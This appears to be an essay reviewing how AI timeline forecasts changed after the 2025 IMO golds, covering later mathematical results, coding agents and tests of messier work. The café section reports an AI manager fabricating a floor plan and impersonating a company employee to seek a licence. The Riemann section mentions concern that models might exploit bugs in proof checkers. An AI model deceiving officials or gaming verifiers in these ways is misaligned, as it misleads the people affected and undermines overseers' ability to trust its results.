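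| How much likelier the golds are if automation comes early | Final estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 19% | Lengthen by less |
| 1.9 times | 25% | No change |
| 3 times | 35% | Shorten |

Christiano's ratio of 2 would roughly cancel the bad news, although that ratio concerned transformative AI by 2040. Lowering the ratio to 1.5, to allow for the unsolved Problem 6, would leave the forecaster at 21%. These ratios don't apply to Greenblatt's actual 15%, because he wrote after the IMO and presumably already knew about the gold-medal results.

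The ratio depends on what someone had expected. In a 2022 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people with excellent records on general forecasting questions, gave a 2.3% chance of an AI winning gold by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6%. Any of them who expected slow progress in AI for the same reasons they thought a gold unlikely had good grounds to shorten their timelines. Mowshowitz said that anyone at 2.3% was not being serious.

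Someone could also react differently to the two companies' results. thebayesian thought Google DeepMind's gold should hardly count as news, since the problems were unusually easy and its specialised 2024 systems might have won gold on them. OpenAI's gold did surprise him, because an ordinary reasoning model won it. Mowshowitz gave that fact more weight in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) and expected large gains in other kinds of reasoning to follow.

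People who already expected fast progress had much less to learn. Epoch AI reviewed the predictions of 421 respondents to a survey about AI progress in 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of the year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high for SWE-bench (88% against an actual 81%) and far too low for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ($16 billion against $30.4 billion). So mathematics gave the typical respondent no reason to change their timelines, while coding was a mild reason to lengthen them and revenue a reason to shorten them.

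In the same survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made bolder predictions about benchmarks than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. One explanation is that some people with long timelines also expect rapid gains on benchmarks but think benchmarks measure little of what matters. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades, is an example. An IMO gold is about equally likely under his view and a short-timelines view, so it is little evidence for one over the other.

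The claim that the golds ruled out longer timelines therefore seems too strong. A forecaster who had hoped for eight-hour coding agents by August, and had expected good results in mathematics anyway, could reasonably lengthen their timeline a little. It was much harder to justify a longer timeline by arguing that reasoning had stalled.

### What moved the forecasts in 2026

Within months, several of the same forecasters had gone from lengthening their timelines to shortening them. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier.

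In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt similarly raised his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 to perhaps 26%.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Start of 2025 | After lengthening | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 | 25% | 15% | About 26% |
| Kokotajlo | Median date for AGI | 2027 | December 2030 | About mid-2029 |
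| Lifland | Median date for AGI | 2032 | January 2035 | About mid-2033 |

Greenblatt was back where he had started, while the other two had reversed only part of their earlier change.

None of them gave contest results as a reason. Kokotajlo listed METR's revised task set, its results for new models, and a shorter estimate of the current doubling time, which he cut from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland cut to 4.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. Other reasons were revenue from coding agents and a comparison of *AI 2027* with events, which found progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Later in 2026, the group changed its main measure to how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and its dates moved slightly closer again.

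Greenblatt's reasons were the new coding models and demonstrations of AI completing software projects that would take people months or years. He now estimated that METR's time horizon had doubled roughly every 3.5 months (about 105 days) in 2025, compared with the 135 days he had estimated in August and the 170 days he had expected after that. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) reports a similar rate, about tenfold growth a year, up from threefold before 2024, but predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

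In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) said that by July 2026 he had shortened his timelines by about a year. He also partly withdrew one of the main arguments for lengthening them. Redwood Research had found that as models took on longer tasks in METR's tests, their cost stayed at around 3% of what a person would cost, so the extra thinking time was not making AI uneconomic. Wiblin still didn't count mathematics as a reason to shorten his timelines. OpenAI's model had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture in May 2026, but he had expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics and was watching for progress at messy work, such as running a shop.

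The 2026 revisions are also relevant to Greenblatt's exchange with his readers. He concluded that models do best when they can easily check their own work as they go, because they can write tests and keep fixing mistakes until the program passes. Models had improved quickly at software in this way, much like the route he had described in August 2025, apparently without needing a breakthrough on hard-to-verify tasks. Techniques from the IMO model may still have helped, since outsiders can't see what went into the later coding models. But Greenblatt thought models' judgement, which is much harder to train, was improving substantially more slowly than their ability to carry out long tasks.

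## Did contest ability carry over to research and other work?

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had an IMO gold medal when he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate. He recalled in July 2025 that he could not have helped any of the research mathematicians there, and he did not accept that machines that could solve IMO problems would be any more useful. Olympiad problems need only high-school techniques. He called it a big open question whether AI could go on to problems that demand a deep understanding of modern research.

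Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave more specific reasons for doubt. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, he contrasted the hour and a half that contestants have for each problem with the months or years that good research takes. One of his recent papers solved a problem he had been thinking about since 2017. He listed likely obstacles for AI: long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He thought many of these also kept AI from doing other jobs. He wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. But he added that some or all of the obstacles might soon be overcome, or might already have been.

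Zvi Mowshowitz found this fair but saw no reason for progress to stop at 100-minute problems, since models had only just moved up from 10-minute ones. He suspected that further tenfold steps would eventually get easier, because someone who can work productively on a problem for a million minutes can probably manage a billion without changing their methods much.

Mechanize, another sceptic, claimed that automating mathematics would create less than 1% as much value as automating software engineering, and suggested that AI companies pursue fewer medals. Mowshowitz replied that what people pay for mathematics today is a poor guide to what cheap and abundant mathematics would be worth. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel complained more broadly that models were becoming more impressive as quickly as people with short timelines predicted, but that their usefulness was growing only as quickly as people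 with long timelines predicted. Wiblin repeated this complaint in a January 2026 article for 80,000 Hours.

### Open problems in mathematics

OpenAI's Sheryl Hsu said in July 2025 that she wouldn't be surprised if models were contributing to original mathematics by the following year. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by leading researchers in their own fields. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) contrasts these with competition problems because they need complete arguments in specialised areas and only experts can readily tell whether an answer is right. But the setters already had solutions, so the challenge could not show whether a model would find something nobody knew.

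A stronger test came in May, with a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Given n points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A grid does better if the unit is longer than the spacing between neighbouring points. For example, a point well inside a grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If the grid is shrunk so that this distance becomes 1, a large grid has nearly 8n pairs. By using better numbers than 65 as the grid grows, Erdős reached n to the power 1 + C/log log n, for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that it must do so for every arrangement.

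OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had proved him wrong. For infinitely many values of n, the model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. Each grid point corresponds to a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with ones from more complicated number systems, whose richer symmetries produce more pairs at the same distance. It used known results from algebraic number theory to show that suitable systems exist.

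OpenAI had not trained the general-purpose model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem, which was one of a collection of Erdős problems used for testing. After the model produced the proof, outside mathematicians checked it and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

According to Wiblin, the model listed possible ways to disprove the conjecture and worked through them until only one was left. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture and spent little time trying to refute it. One had started on the same approach but gave up because it was so laborious. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told reporters that the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new and "just executed like an amazing mathematician," according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans*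 (2026) quotes Litt calling this the first autonomous AI result that he found "exciting in itself".

It is hard to say how far this exceeded the trend. If the problems that models could solve had kept doubling in length every four and a half months, from 100 minutes in July 2025, they would have reached about one working day by May 2026 and a working month only around January 2028. But nobody knows how long a person would have needed to disprove the conjecture, because no person had done it. The hours that people spend on a problem also seem to be a poor guide to its difficulty for a model that can draw on distant branches of mathematics and keep going through tedious work.

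One success is also weak evidence of how often a model fails. Better evidence came on 6 October, when OpenAI published a large batch of results from an internal model, described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 results from about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems posed. Only 78 were counterexamples, so the model could do more than find exceptions to conjectures. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

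Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, including them makes the figure about eleven times higher, which is still low compared with the cost of employing a mathematician for months.

OpenAI's models later proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI announced the proof on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which also covered discoveries in computer science and physics. The proof implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. As in May, outsiders' main job was to understand the result. OpenAI asked experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to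 do this, and described its manuscripts as a kind of raw research data.

These results answer Buzzard's question. Within ten months of the IMO golds, a general-purpose model was using methods far beyond high school to produce research that specialists valued. Buzzard's comparison with his younger self was reasonable, but AI systems went from contests to research in much less time than the years of study medallists usually need.

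### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, having worked on it with Claude. The hypothesis implies the tightest possible bound on how far the number of primes strays from its predicted value. People contributed far more to this proof than to OpenAI's October results. Citing Quanta Magazine, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge provided months of expert guidance, while most of OpenAI's results took a single prompt.

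Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of the work. The proof descends from one that the mathematician Stepanov gave for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Roughly, Stepanov's method works like this:

1. To show that a set of points can't be too large, construct a function that is zero at every point in it.
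2. Make the function vanish to a high order at each point, so that each one counts as many zeros. This order is called multiplicity.
3. A function of limited degree has a limited number of zeros. If each point uses up many of them, there can't be many points.

Multiplicity depends on derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. This led them to theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another and can each imitate some multiplicity. Claude then suggested chaining √X of them together for a weighted count of the primes up to X. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

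Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that current AI could not have produced the proof alone and that an AGI wouldn't have needed Alpöge. Both accounts may be right. Alpöge seems to have chosen the direction, which is the long-term planning on Litt's list, while Claude supplied some of the decisive ideas. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so he has some reason to be generous about its contribution. But we can't tell from one successful collaboration what Claude would have managed without him.

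The checking needed machines too. Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published it only as Lean code. Its 17 million lines are probably more than people have ever written in Lean, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four grounds:

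- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

These grounds match four questions that Buzzard posted eight days before the release. Two of the checkers come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. One of them was new, as its creator, Breitner, recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026). AI models had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and people had begun to worry that an AI might exploit a bug when it couldn't find a proof.

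The proof came 16 months after Litt's "obviously not", but he had only denied that such a proof was clearly in view, and forecasters seem to have agreed with him. On Metaculus, the predicted date for a proof was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and was 2035 just before the announcement, although Mowshowitz notes that many of those forecasts were probably out of date. So the IMO golds had not made the result predictable, even to people who followed AI closely.

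Litt's obstacles may also have been easier to overcome in mathematics than in other fields. A proof in Lean either passes or fails, so the reward is clear even when the proof is too long for anyone to read.

### Coding agents

Doubts about AI's everyday usefulness began to weaken in software. In October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade. Two months later, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin attributes the change mainly to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Programmers who used it over December found they could finally hand it whole projects, and some got complete apps or games from a single short prompt after it worked on its own for 10 or 20 hours.

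This happened without visible progress on continual learning (learning on the job), which many people had considered essential. Wiblin attributes it to more data and computation, which made errors at each step rarer until delegating a well-specified task was quicker than doing it oneself. This is plausible because a modest gain in reliability at each step can turn an annoying tool into a useful one. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 50-step task without error about 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time does so about 78% of the time.

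That also suggests a different reading of Patel's contrast, in which usefulness may lag behind impressiveness until a model is reliable enough to delegate to, and then catch up quickly. Wiblin raised this possibility in a February update to the article for 80,000 Hours, and doubted that the underlying technology had necessarily sped up. By May 2026, Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $47 billion, and Mechanize's claim that software is worth far more than mathematics looks sound so far, at least commercially, though it has little bearing on when AGI arrives.

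Research at AI companies is a harder test, because it combines programming with judgement about what to try. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded at about 75% of difficult, open-ended programming tasks, up from 10% nine months earlier. It also looked at past research decisions that its staff considered mistaken, and Claude Mythos suggested a better direction for 64% of them. Where staff thought they had chosen well, the model improved on their choice only 20% of the time. As Wiblin points out, other AI models judged which direction was better, so the 64% and 20% figures are uncertain.

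### Messier work

Results were much weaker in work further from programming. Wiblin reviewed several tests in July 2026, listed here roughly from the tidiest work to the messiest.

| Test | The work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions | Graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Running a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | Models made about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier; a good human could make over $60,000 |
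| AA-Briefcase | A month of work in fields such as product management | Fable completed everything in a task about 3% of the time |
| Andon Labs' café in Stockholm | Managing a real café, including two human baristas | The café's cash fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |

The café's AI manager arranged the electricity and broadband and usually ordered the day's food on time. It also made up a floor plan for a permit application, impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence, and bought 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them. The company's AI-run shop in San Francisco coped with daily operations but gave almost no thought to long-term strategy, and its balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months. Most new cafés run by people also fail, and rent accounted for most of the shop's losses, so these results are not disastrous. Still, neither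 business is evidence that an AI can do a manager's whole job.

GDPval suggests that models can improve even on tasks where a program can't check the answer. On its tasks, the best models went from beating professionals about 40% of the time in September 2025 to beating them almost always. AI graders replaced human ones during that period, which may inflate the models' scores, but those same graders had preferred the human answers less than a year earlier. Unlike in GDPval, nobody breaks the work of running the café or the vending machine into tasks first. The manager has to notice what needs doing, and may not learn for weeks whether a decision was sensible.

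Models were getting better at such work too. Wiblin said they had gone from catastrophic failure to "mere failure". He could find no measure showing whether the gap between tidy and messy tasks was growing or shrinking, and considered this one of the most important open questions for forecasting AI's effects.

### What caused the gains

The success of coding agents may not show that contest skill had spread to ordinary work. Before that success was clear, Wiblin wrote in his January article for 80,000 Hours that if the new agents worked as well as people hoped, it would be because Anthropic had trained them on tasks requiring autonomy, not because reasoning skills had generalised. He offered no experiment to support this, but it is consistent with Anthropic's record in mathematics. The company was not among those that announced an IMO gold in 2025, and its models were then relatively poor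 at the subject.

The case for a direct link is stronger within mathematics. In July 2025, OpenAI's Jerry Tworek said the breakthrough behind the IMO gold would reach a later model, probably around the end of the year. Noam Brown said the mathematical data his team had collected would also go into future models. Google planned to give a version of its gold-winning system to mathematicians and then to paying subscribers. Like OpenAI's IMO model, the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was general-purpose and worked in ordinary language without mathematical tools.

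Alexander Wei said the IMO model "knew" that it had no correct solution to Problem 6, and that this ability was one of the early signs that had excited the team. Recognising a failed argument is useful in research because most approaches fail. In the search that refuted Erdős, all but one did. But OpenAI didn't mention the IMO model when it announced that result, so any connection between the two is a guess.

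Companies used reinforcement learning to train both the contest systems and the coding agents, on different tasks, and this may be why both improved. After Wiblin's January article, several AI researchers told him that this kind of training does more than make models cheaper or more consistent. Older models almost never completed software tasks longer than about ten minutes, however much time they had to think, while newer ones can often handle tasks that take people hours. If the researchers are right, the IMO golds were a sign of what reinforcement learning could do on other tasks, even if training on proofs didn't improve a model's programming.

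On this account, progress should be fastest where companies can score a model's attempts, and slower in work like running a café. According to Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly expected the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", and feared this would include improving AI itself.

A company could test these explanations by giving a model extra reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, then checking whether it also got better at programming or running a shop. The companies may well have done this, but as of July 2026 Wiblin knew of no published results showing how much such gains carry over.
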